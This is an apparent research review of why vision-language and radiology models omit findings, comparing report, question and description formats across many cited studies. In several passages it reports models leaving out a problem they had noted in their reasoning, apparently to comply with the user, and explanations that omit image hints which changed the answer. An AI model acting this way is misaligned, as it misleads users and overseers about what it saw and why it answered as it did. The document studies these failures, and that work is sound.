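When a radiologist's report doesn't mention a finding, the radiologist may have looked for it and found nothing, seen it and considered it irrelevant, or missed it. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) points out that radiologists may leave out visible findings that don't matter given the patient's history. A model trained on their reports learns from these omissions, even if it never sees the history that explains them.

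Conventions also vary between countries, and radiologists in Korea usually write concisely. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared reports on chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients at a Korean hospital. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, and MedGemma's had 275. Three specialists judged the reports without knowing who or what had written them, and in 13.9% of their ratings of radiologists' reports they found a clinically significant miss that they considered unacceptable. The figure was 16.8% for MedGemma and 5.3% for AIRead, a commercial model whose reports had a median length of ten words. Two of the authors are affiliated with AIRead's maker, and a strike had increased the radiologists' workload during part of the study. MedGemma's long reports therefore didn't have a lower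 rate of unacceptable misses than the radiologists' short ones, and some of the radiologists' omissions were mistakes.

CT-RATE's labels come from the radiologists' reports, as Lee and colleagues note. If a radiologist sees a tiny nodule but doesn't mention it, the scan is labeled as having no nodule. A model that answers "yes" when asked about the nodule is then charged with a false alarm, while the model's report is counted as correct if it leaves the nodule out. Some of HuluMed's 184 false alarms may therefore be real findings, and the true gap between diagnosis and report could be larger than the measured one. Only rereading the scans could show how often this happens.

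The labels are also a limited test of RadBERT. It matched them almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98.1, but this mainly shows that it works on radiologists' reports. It may do worse on reports from models that write differently.

Scores that compare a report's wording with a radiologist's depend even more on convention. Lee and colleagues trained a version of their model to choose a template (a typical opening and pattern of normal statements) before writing. For 1,922 scans, they gave the model the template the radiologist had used and left its decisions about findings unchanged. On these scans, the RadGraph-XL score, which measures how much the findings and relations in two reports overlap, rose from 24.8 to 42.0. Across the full test set, the F1 for the 18 findings hardly changed (62.39 to 62.41). A model can thus match a radiologist's report much more closely without conveying any more of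 the abnormalities.

### Training on reports

To test whether the five models in the first study had had too little practice at writing CT reports, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on pairs of scans and radiologists' reports. Macro-F1 on CT-RATE rose for every model except CT-CHAT, and HuluMed's went from 21.3 to 37.7. All five still scored lower on reports than they had on questions before fine-tuning, by 0.8 points for MedGemma and up to 13.7 for CT-CHAT. On Merlin, the remaining gaps were 6.5 points for HuluMed and 7.9 for RadSight.

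Whether fine-tuning closes the gap depends on the averaging method. When all findings are pooled, three of the five models do at least as well in their fine-tuned reports as on questions: MedGemma (an F1 of 38.3 in reports against 30.5 on questions), Lingshu (31.8 against 30.1) and HuluMed (48.5 against 47.6). MedGemma scores higher in reports because, as the counts above show, its fine-tuned reports contain about as many correct findings as its answers did, with fewer than half the false alarms. The remaining macro-F1 gap for these models must come mainly from less common findings, which count for less in the pooled score. This gap still matters, because a rare finding can be the most important one in a scan.

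When Wang and colleagues added the list of 18 findings to the original report prompt, macro-F1 rose for all five models, and three of them scored higher than they did after fine-tuning. MedGemma's score matched its score on questions. HuluMed's F1 rose to 36.1, but its precision fell from 52.5% to 31.0% as its recall rose from 15.4% to 59.5%, a balance much closer to the one it shows when answering questions. Part of the original gap between questions and reports therefore comes from whether the prompt names the findings, and naming a finding makes the model more likely to say it is present in either format.

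Checking a whole list can still be harder than answering one question at a time. *RadVLM* (Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) notes that CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, had done well on binary questions but struggled to identify all the abnormalities in an image at once, even when the prompt listed every possible label.

### Deciding on the findings before writing

Wang and colleagues propose a method called DeCAD, which makes the model commit to a list of findings before it writes. It has three steps, each building on the one before:

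1. The model lists the abnormalities it finds in the scan and then writes a report based on both the scan and the list. Qwen-Max, a language model, extracted the lists for training from the radiologists' reports.
2. The model does this separately for each region of the body, such as the lungs or the heart, and a program joins the parts.
3. For each region, the model receives only the visual tokens that belong to it.

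The table gives macro-F1 on CT-RATE:

| Model | Questions | Fine-tuned on reports | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuluMed-7B | 46.3 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 51.4 | 49.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 24.6 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| RadSight-8B | 49.7 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| CT-CHAT | 31.4 | 17.7 | 30.7 | 36.6 | 35.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 20.6 | 19.8 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 34.3 |

With the first two steps, every model except RadSight scored higher in its reports than its original version did on questions. The third step made little difference for these models, but it raised F1 from 41.6 to 52.1 in a model that the researchers built themselves, with an image encoder trained region by region.

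Even with a higher F1, the reports still omit many findings that the model would confirm if asked. After two steps, HuluMed's reports have a recall of 48.6%, far below the 87.2% on questions, but their precision is 61.2% instead of 33.4%. Some of the gain may come from better recognition, because the lists also give the model extra training in recognising findings.

When the researchers' own model listed findings before writing a report, its reports contained 47.3% of the labelled findings, compared with 22.2% when it wrote reports directly. The lists contained 48.1%, and the reports seldom left out a listed finding, which suggests that most omissions arise before the report is written. A first step that only classified the scan as normal or abnormal didn't help, so that step has to cover specific findings.

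Lee and colleagues used yes/no answers for this purpose. Their model answers "yes" or "no" for all 18 findings, writes short notes on each abnormality and its location, and then writes the report. Its reports reached a macro-F1 of 62.8, compared with 54.5 for a version that wrote the notes but skipped the yes/no answers and 39.3 for one that wrote the report directly. The probe did no better than these reports, whether or not it had to mark the same number of findings.

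The answers alone were not enough. In a shorter training experiment, adding them lowered recall from 59.4% to 43.5%, because a model trained in the ordinary way answers "no" to anything it considers less than 50% likely. The researchers therefore made errors on findings that are present more costly. If such an error costs c times as much as a false alarm, the best policy is to answer "yes" whenever the probability of the finding is above

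1 / (1 + c)

For a hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach slides up into the chest, c was 4.88, so the model should answer "yes" when the probability of a hernia is above about 17%. With these values of c, recall rose to 66.4% and F1 rose from 54.2 to 59.2.

The reports depend on the answers that precede them. When Lee and colleagues changed a "no" to a "yes" and let the model continue, the report stated the finding in 92% of cases. When they changed a "yes" to a "no", the report stated it in only 5.4%. Wrong answers therefore get into the report. In one case, the researchers forced a "yes" for lung nodules on a scan not labeled as having them, and the model described small nodules in both lungs.

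Other recent systems completely separate identifying findings from writing the report. In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Fink, 2026), a model predicts a set of findings from a chest X-ray and passes it to a fixed template or a language model. In *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent starts with another patient's report as a draft, asks a vision model questions about the new scan, and has a language model correct the draft. In both systems, researchers can check the findings separately from the final report.

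All these scores measure whether a report mentions a finding and show little about how well the report describes it. When a radiologist had placed a finding on one side of the body, the reports by Lee and colleagues' best model put it on both sides in 51% of cases. A checklist also doesn't help with findings that aren't on it. In the scan with the stent and the nodules, this model reported all four labelled findings but called the upper abdominal organs normal. The radiologist had noted a fatty liver, which is not among the 18 findings on the checklist.

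## Unexpected objects left out during another task

The CT models left out findings even when the prompt asked for a comprehensive report. A narrower request can cause more omissions, in people as well as in models. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when a person attending to a task fails to notice a fully visible but unexpected object. In the best-known experiment, people watch a video and count how often players in white shirts pass a ball, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) also describes a version in which radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. Of the 24 radiologists, 20 missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

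In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) looked for a similar effect in AI models. The inattentional gap is how much less often a model reports a safety-critical detail when the prompt sets a narrow task than when it asks for everything. Shin's formula only counts cases where the model reports the detail under the open prompt, which excludes details it can't recognise. But this rule also makes a negative gap impossible, and a model that randomly mentioned an object in 80% of its replies under either prompt would show a gap of 20 points. The figures below are therefore the plain report rates under each prompt, which don't have this problem.

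### Dangerous findings in a text

Shin's first study used 64 short texts and no images. Each text described a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that presses on the lung and heart). When asked for all clinically significant findings, the four models mentioned the dangerous one nearly every time. When asked for "a detailed work-up of the nodule", GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

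With a stricter prompt to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the other finding, but this mainly shows that they follow explicit restrictions. The request for a work-up is more informative, because a doctor who asks for one would still want to hear about a pneumothorax.

The work-up figures probably overstate the omissions somewhat, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply and may have missed some findings mentioned further on. Shin repeated the request three weeks later with judges who read the full replies, and the two OpenAI models then mentioned the finding in 19 to 20% of cases.

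Shin also gave 24 of the texts to three larger models. With the narrow prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the dangerous finding in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but many of its replies were empty because its reasoning had used up the output limit. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96% of cases, and in one reply called it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". A model can therefore mention such a finding despite a narrow instruction.

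How often models mention a hazard also depends on what it is. In 36 texts about driving, with hazards that included a child entering the road, the original four models mentioned the hazard in 58 to 97% of cases, although the prompt asked only about the vehicle ahead.

### A star on a chest X-ray

For the image study, Shin took 12 medical images of the chest and added either a yellow star or a faint translucent disc over the left or right lung, making 48 pictures. Shin gave each picture to the original four models with each of two prompts: "carefully count the pairs of ribs" and "describe everything you see, including anything unexpected or artificial". A system message described the images as synthetic research material, because some models had refused to interpret medical images without it.

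GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply mentioned the object, and a reply counted only if both found a mention. Their Cohen's kappa across 375 replies was 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both judges were also among the models tested. When Shin rescored Haiku's replies with GPT-4o-mini alone, no rate changed by more than 5 points.

The models reported the disc at rates of 0.00 to 0.70 when counting ribs and 0.67 to 0.96 when describing the picture. They reported the star at rates of 0.00 to 0.54 when counting and 0.79 to 0.96 when describing.

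Shin later found that two of the 12 images were duplicates and that two others weren't X-rays at all, but an anatomical drawing and a photograph of old equipment. Without these, eight different X-rays remain, or 16 pictures per object. The table shows how often the models mentioned the object in this smaller set, in percent:

| Model | Star, counting | Star, describing | Disc, counting | Disc, describing |
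|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 | 94 | 81 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 88 | 50 | 81 |

In this set, no model mentioned an object when counting and omitted it when describing the same picture, so random variation between replies can't explain the pattern. But the sample is small, and Sonnet's difference for the disc is based on three pictures.

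A prompt that asks for artificial objects may also lead a model to invent some. As a control, Shin showed the models 11 of the images without an added object. No model claimed to see one while counting. When describing, GPT-4o claimed one in 4 of the 11 images, Sonnet in 2, GPT-4o-mini in 1 and Haiku in none. GPT-4o had mentioned the added object in 86% of the matching pictures. Correcting for its false claims in the same way as for guesses lowers this to about 78%, still far above its rate of zero when counting.

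### What the instruction makes relevant

In CaptionQA, specific questions brought out details that open descriptions had left out. In Shin's image study, asking for the number of ribs suppressed mention of a star, while asking for an open description brought it out. These results are compatible because CaptionQA's questions were about the missing details, while the number of ribs has nothing to do with a star. Whether a model reports something depends on what the instruction makes relevant, so a narrow request can either bring out a detail or suppress it.

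Length alone doesn't explain the omissions. Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule in 24 of the texts. With one question, replies averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Haiku mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, but the two OpenAI models still never did. Shin concludes that the intended breadth of a model's report matters more than the number of questions. Haiku's result fits this, but adding a warning also makes a reply longer, so it is unclear which caused which.

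The open prompt in the image study allows a long answer, but it also comes close to asking about the star by requesting "anything unexpected or artificial". The study did not test a neutral request such as "Describe this image in detail", which might have led models to mention the star less often.

### Did the models notice the object while counting?

GPT-4o may have left out the star because the prompt asked only for the number of ribs, and a normal answer to that question includes nothing else. This is a simpler explanation than that GPT-4o noticed the star and withheld it.

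Shin replies that instruction-following is not a rival explanation. People in the gorilla experiment also missed the gorilla because they were following instructions to count passes, and Shin argues that a prompt narrows what a model reports in the same way. Shin adds that the omission is no safer when the model is following instructions, since a patient can still be harmed if the model was asked the wrong question.

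The point about safety holds whether or not the model noticed anything. The comparison with people is weaker because the gorilla experimenters ask participants after the counting whether they noticed anything else, and Shin's study has no such step. Without that question, almost everyone would hand in only a number, and people who had seen the gorilla would count as having missed it. Hults and colleagues count a study as a test of inattentional blindness only if it includes a direct question or an action that clearly reveals noticing. Shin compares the models' omission rates for the star (46 to 100%) with the 83% of radiologists who missed the gorilla, but the two figures measure different things.

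The open prompt shows that GPT-4o can report the star when describing the picture, but it can't replace the missing question because the description and the count come from separate runs. Even if the model computes the same thing at the image positions in both runs, the steps that produce the count may not use the part of the image that contains the star. Sonnet has evidently registered the star when it mentions it while counting, but if a model doesn't mention the star, we can't tell from the reply alone whether the model registered it.

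A follow-up question would help, but its answer would also need careful interpretation. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people judged the lengths of two lines while an unexpected red line appeared at one side. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% then picked the side where it had appeared, against 50% for guessing. Other experiments in the study included trials with no extra object and showed that people lean towards answering "no". A person who denies noticing something may therefore still have perceived part of it.

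When a model correctly answers "yes" to a question about the object, it may have detected the object during the original task or only after being asked. A person has to answer from memory, but the image usually stays in the model's context, so the question itself may help the model find the object, as in CaptionQA. The test also needs images without the object, to check for false reports. In *Looked but didn't see*, Raymond, Duong and colleagues (2026) put a gorilla into lung CT scans and found that vision-language models could detect it but sometimes missed it, depending on the model and the type of stimulus. They also tested BiomedParse, a medical model that marks regions of an image, and it flagged a "gorilla" in 82% of the frames from videos without one.

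A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence that it noticed something without reporting it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks with a hidden problem, such as a product page that names one brand in the title and another in the specifications. They asked for the reasoning and the final answer in separate parts. GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but in its final answer in only 17.7%. In at least 23% of cases, it therefore wrote down the problem but left it out of the answer. The four open models showed no such gap.

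Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o suppresses mention of the problem to comply with the user. The two-part format may also contribute, since a model that has stated the problem in one part may be less likely to repeat it in the other. Without this format, GPT-4o identified the problem in 35.4% of its answers, twice as often as with the format.

They also asked directly about each type of problem, for example whether the object named in the task was present. OpenAI's o3 answered correctly in 83% of cases, compared with 31% when it had to raise the problem unprompted. The correct answer to the direct question was always "yes" for some types of problem and always "no" for others, so a model that favoured one answer could do well on some types without recognising the problem. But o3 scored at least 75% on all four types, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer.

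### Misleading marks that go unmentioned

A model's explanation can also leave out something in the image that changed its answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colours of polygons and added hints that favoured a wrong option, using marks in the image, a sentence in the prompt, or both. The main comparison used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without hints. A language model labelled which hints each explanation mentioned, and its labels matched people's final labels in 112 of 113 judgments on a checked sample.

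With the marks alone, Qwen2.5-VL chose the wrong option they favoured in 44 of the 50 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention them. Unlike with Shin's star, there is evidence that the unmentioned marks affected the model, because its answers changed. But this doesn't show that the model identified the marks as a hint.

When the researchers added the written hint, the number of such errors rose to 49. The explanations for these errors mentioned:

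- only the written hint in 35 cases,
- only the marks in 3,
- both in 5,
- neither in 6.

The explanations did not mention the marks in 41 of the 49 cases, although most seemed open about having received a hint. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi had already found in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) that models mention visual hints less often than written ones.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn that these counts don't show whether a model failed to perceive the marks or perceived them but didn't report them. Telling the two apart would require separately asking the model to identify the marks. When both hints are present, the written one alone may also have caused the error.

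The pattern varies between models. Qwen3.5-9B mentioned the marks in 32 of 48 scenes and followed them in 8. InternVL3.5-8B followed them in 31 of 33 scenes and mentioned them in 27 of those, so a model can mention a hint and still follow it. On 40 scenes with both hints, telling Qwen2.5-VL to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any hints reduced the errors in which it mentioned no hint from 6 to 0, but the model still made 39 errors.

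*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) includes an identification question, which the other studies lack. Models judged whether an image and a request, each harmless alone, become unsafe in combination, and a separate question checked whether they had recognised the crucial detail in the image. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model wrongly judged an unsafe image to be safe, it answered that question correctly, so most of the misses involved details that the model could recognise when asked.

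## Comparison questions answered wrongly after correct descriptions

Models can describe two objects correctly and still give the wrong answer to a closed-form question comparing them. This is one of the simplest cases in which a model recognises every detail it needs but judges them wrongly. The gap between formats is the reverse of the one in most of the earlier experiments.

Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, used 670 questions from GQA about whether two things in a photograph have the same colour or material. They tested eight open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, three models from the Qwen-VL series, Qwen3.5 and three from the InternVL series. Each model first gave what they call the direct answer, responding to the original question with the image in view. In separate conversations, it then answered an open question about each thing, such as "What is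 the color of the frisbee?", in one or two words. A fixed rule compared the two replies and returned "same" if the words matched and "different" if they did not.

One photograph shows a white frisbee and a red dress. All eight models described the frisbee as white and the dress as red. When asked whether the colours differ, InternVL3 answered "no", and six of the other models also got the question wrong.

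### How often the descriptions were right

The eight models gave 1,679 wrong direct answers. For 66.3% of these, comparing the model's own descriptions gave the right answer. The 66.3% counts 203 cases as failures because the model didn't describe one of the two things. Where it described both, the comparison was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. In 283 other cases, the direct answer was right and the comparison was wrong.

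The comparison can be right even if a description is wrong. For example, if a model calls the red dress orange, "white" and "orange" still differ. Wu and Latecki therefore checked the descriptions against GQA's annotations wherever these identified both things. Among the wrong answers that the comparison corrected, both descriptions matched the annotations in 98.2% of cases where the two things were the same, but in only 61.3% where they differed. Some mismatches are probably just different words for the same colour. Counting a word as correct if at least six of the eight models used it raises the 61.3% to 70.3%. Most of the corrections therefore rest on accurate descriptions, but some were right by luck.

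### Two kinds of bias

In their direct answers, five of the eight models leaned towards "different" and three towards "same". Qwen3.5 mostly answered "different", so it was right about 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that were the same. InternVL3.5 leaned towards "same" and was right about 51.8% of the pairs that differed and 76.2% of those that were the same.

Three quarters of the pairs in the test differ, which favors the bias toward answering "different". A model that always answered "different" would score 75% on the 670 questions, more than the eight models' average of 69%. Qwen3.5 had the most accurate direct answers of the eight despite having the strongest bias.

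Wu and Latecki also asked about each pair twice, once whether the two things were the same and once whether they were different. On average across eight models, the two answers contradicted each other for 31.4% of the pairs. Without LLaVA-1.5, which contradicted itself on 91.6%, the average falls to 22.8%.

They treat both results as signs of one answer bias, but a preference for a verdict ("same" or "different") differs from a preference for a word ("yes" or "no"). A model that judges every pair to be different answers "no" to "same?" and "yes" to "different?", so it never contradicts itself. Qwen3.5 leaned towards "different" but contradicted itself on only 5.7% of pairs, whereas LLaVA-1.5 nearly always gave the same word to both questions. A test that only reverses the wording would therefore miss most of Qwen3.5's bias.

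### A clearer view hardly helps

If the models answered wrongly because they couldn't see the two things well enough, a better view should help. For 600 of the questions, Wu and Latecki cut both things out of the photograph using GQA's annotated boxes, enlarged them and showed them side by side. Average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.3%. Drawing boxes around the two things in the original photograph lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Comparing the descriptions the models had given from the unaltered photograph raised it from 68.2% to 83.8%.

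Enlarged crops hardly helped, even though they leave little irrelevant image to attend to. This is some evidence against Fan and colleagues' explanation that closed-form questions draw attention away from the relevant part of an image. Their explanation might be expected to apply to comparison questions, because they found the most inconsistency in tasks involving several objects, such as counting and spatial relations. The models may still attend too little to the image as a whole when the question is closed-form, which cropping would not change.

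### Giving the descriptions back

The next experiment tested whether a model answers correctly when the prompt includes its own descriptions. Wu and Latecki asked each original question again, adding a sentence that said how the model had earlier described the two things, for example that it had described the frisbee as white and the dress as red. They did this with the photograph, with a plain grey image instead, and with no image. The results cover seven models and only those questions for which a model had described both things being compared. When asked directly, the models answered these questions correctly 73.2% of the time.

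| Shown with the descriptions | Accuracy | Followed descriptions that agreed with the direct answer | Followed descriptions that disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 79.9% | 92.2% | 78.7% |
| Grey image | 86.3% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| No image | 88.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The descriptions raised accuracy by 6.8 points when the models also had the photograph and by 15.0 points when they did not. Without the photograph, the models followed their descriptions 99.7% of the time, so they can compare two words almost perfectly. With it, they tended to ignore descriptions that contradicted their direct answer, even though those were the descriptions that could have corrected it.

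The pattern was the same when both descriptions matched GQA's annotations, which gave the models less reason to overrule them. In 571 such cases, the descriptions contradicted the direct answer. The models failed to follow the descriptions in 112 of these when shown the photograph, 13 when shown the grey image and none when shown no image.

Wu and Latecki conclude that the bias enters when a model decides with the image in view. The test with a grey image supports this, because it kept the prompt's wording and removed only the photograph's content. However, that prompt instructed the model to "Use the image to answer the question" and to choose the answer the image supports, while the prompt without an image instructed it to answer "according to the description". A model that gives the photograph more weight than its earlier descriptions is therefore partly following instructions. A better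 test would keep the photograph but instruct the model to answer from its descriptions, and the paper doesn't report one.

LLaVA-1.5 is missing from the table because it couldn't do the comparison. Without the image, its answers agreed with its own descriptions only 58.2% of the time, and its accuracy was 45.7%. The fixed rule, which does the comparison for the model, reached 77.2% with the same descriptions.

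### Describe, don't decide

The method that Wu and Latecki built from these results needs no training and has three steps:

1. A program finds the two things and the property in the text of the question. The model describes each thing in a separate conversation, with the image but without the original question. It may also reply "cannot tell".
2. Either the fixed rule or the model itself decides from the two descriptions, without the image.
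3. The program averages this decision with the direct answer. If a description is missing, it keeps the direct answer.

For each possible answer y, the average is

p(y) = ½ × p_image(y) + ½ × p_descriptions(y)

Here p_image is the probability the model gives to y in its direct answer, and p_descriptions is the probability from the second step. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 in its direct answer about the frisbee and the dress. The fixed rule always gives one answer a probability of 1, in this case "yes". The average for "yes" is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 1 = 0.55, so the final answer is "yes". With the fixed rule, the final answer follows the descriptions however confident the direct answer is. The averaging only matters if the model makes the decision in step 2. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.60 in that step, the average would be 0.35 and the final answer would be "no".

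The main test had 957 questions on images that Wu and Latecki had not used to develop the method. It included the 670 questions above. For the other 287, such as whether a group of animals belongs to one species, the method keeps the direct answer. Average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 83.2%. The table also gives results for when a model described the objects and then answered in the same reply, with the image still in view.

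| Model | Direct answer | Describes and answers in one reply | Three-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.9 | 35.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.8 | 63.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.2 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.0 | 80.5 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.4 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 73.5 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.7 | 78.3 | 82.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.8 | 76.8 | 81.4 |

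Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 71.0% on pairs that were the same and from 72.2% to 88.6% on pairs that differed, so the gain doesn't come from answering "different" more often. The fixed rule has no list of synonyms, so it can wrongly label a matching pair as different, for example when a model calls one car "grey" and the other "silver". Qwen2.5-VL gained only 2.3 points, mainly because it replied "cannot tell" for 46% of the things it had to describe.

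In Wu and Latecki's tests, describing and answering in one reply raised the scores of the six newer models by 5.6 points on average, compared with 8.8 points for the three-step method. Wu and Latecki report that the single reply hardly helps, but their overall average gain of 0.1 points includes large losses for the two oldest models. For newer models, writing the descriptions first therefore achieves over half of the three-step method's gain, even though the model can still see the image when it answers.

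### Short answers are not captions

Wu and Latecki use "descriptions" to mean one- or two-word answers to open questions. Each question names an object and a property, so the model doesn't have to choose what to mention. Their main result is therefore a gap between two kinds of question, and does not show that free-form descriptions are more accurate than closed-form answers.

The usual gap returns with actual captions. Three of the models responded to the prompt "Describe this image in detail", with a limit of 512 tokens. Their captions mentioned both things in only 34 to 51% of cases. When the models answered from their captions without the image, their accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 77.2% when they answered directly. The information missing from the captions lowered accuracy more than removing the image raised it.

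Even short descriptions depend on how the tester asks for them. When the models described both things in one reply, they more often used different words for the two, and accuracy on matching pairs fell from 71.0% to 61.8%.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

The problem isn't limited to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the same study, the method improved Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 6 to 8 points on three other sets of comparisons. On the main test, that model's direct answers were right 82.8% of the time, about as often as the smaller models' answers with the method.

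Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, tested a wider range of models on 12,000 school-level chemistry and biology questions. Each model answered with the image, and also with its own description in place of the image. All 15 open models, from 0.5 to 78 billion parameters, did better with their descriptions, by an average of 7.8 points in chemistry and 5.7 in biology. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was at most 0.8 points.

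Kukreja and colleagues blame the part of the open models that connects vision and language, but scores alone can't show which part is at fault. The models also saw the question before they wrote their descriptions, so they may have started working towards the answer even though they were told only to describe. A model that already reasons at length before answering would gain less from this extra step, which might explain some of the difference between open and proprietary models.

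An earlier experiment suggests that a preference for "same" or "different" can't be the whole explanation. *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images of computer-generated objects, each in one of the four corners. When asked where an object was, the model was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was 73.3% when its own caption replaced the image, and 58.0% when it had both. The image therefore reduced the benefit of the caption even though the question involved no comparison. These captions were also targeted descriptions, because the prompt asked for each object's category and location. Weng and colleagues report that replacing images with captions also helped GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

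### When removing the image isn't enough

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, gave models a much harder decision than comparing "white" with "red". Each image showed up to eight cards with a price, a weight, a colour and other properties, and the model had to choose a set that met several conditions, such as a total budget and a rule about which cards could go together.

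Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown one at a time, but when shown eight cards, it chose a valid set in only 19.75% of cases. Its success rate rose to 33.50% when it was given the same facts as text, so most of the failures remained without an image. Gemma-3-12B did worse with text than with the image.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had more trouble working out a valid set of cards than finding cards the prompt described. It identified all the described cards in 97.5% of cases but worked out a valid set itself in 12.25%. A wrong answer after correct descriptions can therefore have at least two causes. The model may be biased when it answers with the image present, or it may be unable to combine the facts in any format. Asking the same question with the correct facts given as text helps to separate these causes.

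### A removed part reported as visible

Models can give wrong answers even to questions about a single object when the image contradicts what the object normally looks like. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) took photographs of ordinary objects and removed one essential part from each, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. They asked nine models from 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

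Across 452 edited photographs, the models correctly answered "not visible" 40 to 70% of the time, while on the unedited originals they were right 94 to 100% of the time. Three people who didn't know which images had been edited answered correctly for 98% of the edited ones. That figure is somewhat favourable to people, because the researchers redid any edit that at least two of the three missed.

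As with the frisbee and the dress, correct information in the prompt didn't always change a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues showed each model its first answer along with a report from a simulated detector that had not found the part, and asked it to reconsider. Between 44% and 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, depending on the model. But here the information came from an outside source, and there was some reason to doubt that source.

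Five of the models also did a task closer to free description, which was to list every part of the object they could see. This prompt didn't name the missing part. The table shows how often the models reported the part in each format, in percent:

| Model | Removed part, question | Removed part, list | Present part, question | Present part, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.9 | 19.8 | 97.1 | 86.4 |
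| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.8 | 27.2 | 98.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.1 | 36.9 | 99.8 | 88.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.9 | 42.7 | 96.5 | 88.1 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 60.4 | 49.4 | 96.2 | 89.6 |

All five models reported the removed part less often in their lists than in their answers. But they also left out 10 to 14% of the parts that were present, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the model noticed the removal. Luo and colleagues correct for this by subtracting how often the list lacked the same part on the originals. For Gemini, that is 80.2% minus 13.6%, or 66.6 points, compared with the 70.1% of cases in which it answered "not visible". By this measure, the two formats differ by 0.4 to 7.7 points, and the five models rank in the same order in both.

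The subtraction is too strict on the lists. A model that has noticed the removal leaves the part out anyway, so ordinary omissions can only inflate the score on the remaining images. If a model that wrongly takes the part to be there reports it as often as it reports parts that really are there, the share of removals it notices is

1 − (rate of reporting the removed part / rate of reporting the present part)

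For Gemini, the formula gives 77% with the list and 69% with the question. The estimate is higher with the list for all five models, by about 8 to 16 points. These estimates are rough because the list test included 12 additional pairs of images and the assumption about reporting may not hold exactly.

The answer options may explain part of this difference. In two of the three options, the part is visible. A model that is unsure can choose "hard to see", which counts as wrong on an edited photograph, whereas in a list it can leave the part out. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have the largest differences between the formats and chose "hard to see" most often, for 22% and 18% of the edited photographs.

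## What the model holds internally and fails to report

When a model describes things correctly but then answers a question about them wrongly, the two replies alone don't show where the information was lost. With open models, researchers can look for the information in the hidden states that each layer computes for every token.

### What the order of the tokens implies

In most vision-language models the image tokens come before the request, and each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The hidden state at position i in one layer therefore depends only on the previous layer's states up to position i:

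h_i(layer L) = f(h_1(layer L − 1), …, h_i(layer L − 1))

The image tokens therefore have the same hidden states whether the model is asked about the red cup or asked to describe the kitchen, so a format gap can arise only in how later tokens use those states. The states also don't change as the model writes. If the model invents a vase in the sixth sentence of a caption, the image tokens still have the states they had during the first.

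The image tokens may contain only colours and edges, which the model uses at later tokens to identify a cup when asked about one. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that the tokens of a request such as "describe the image" store global information about the image in their hidden states. A question has different tokens from a request for a description, so the information they take from the image can differ too.

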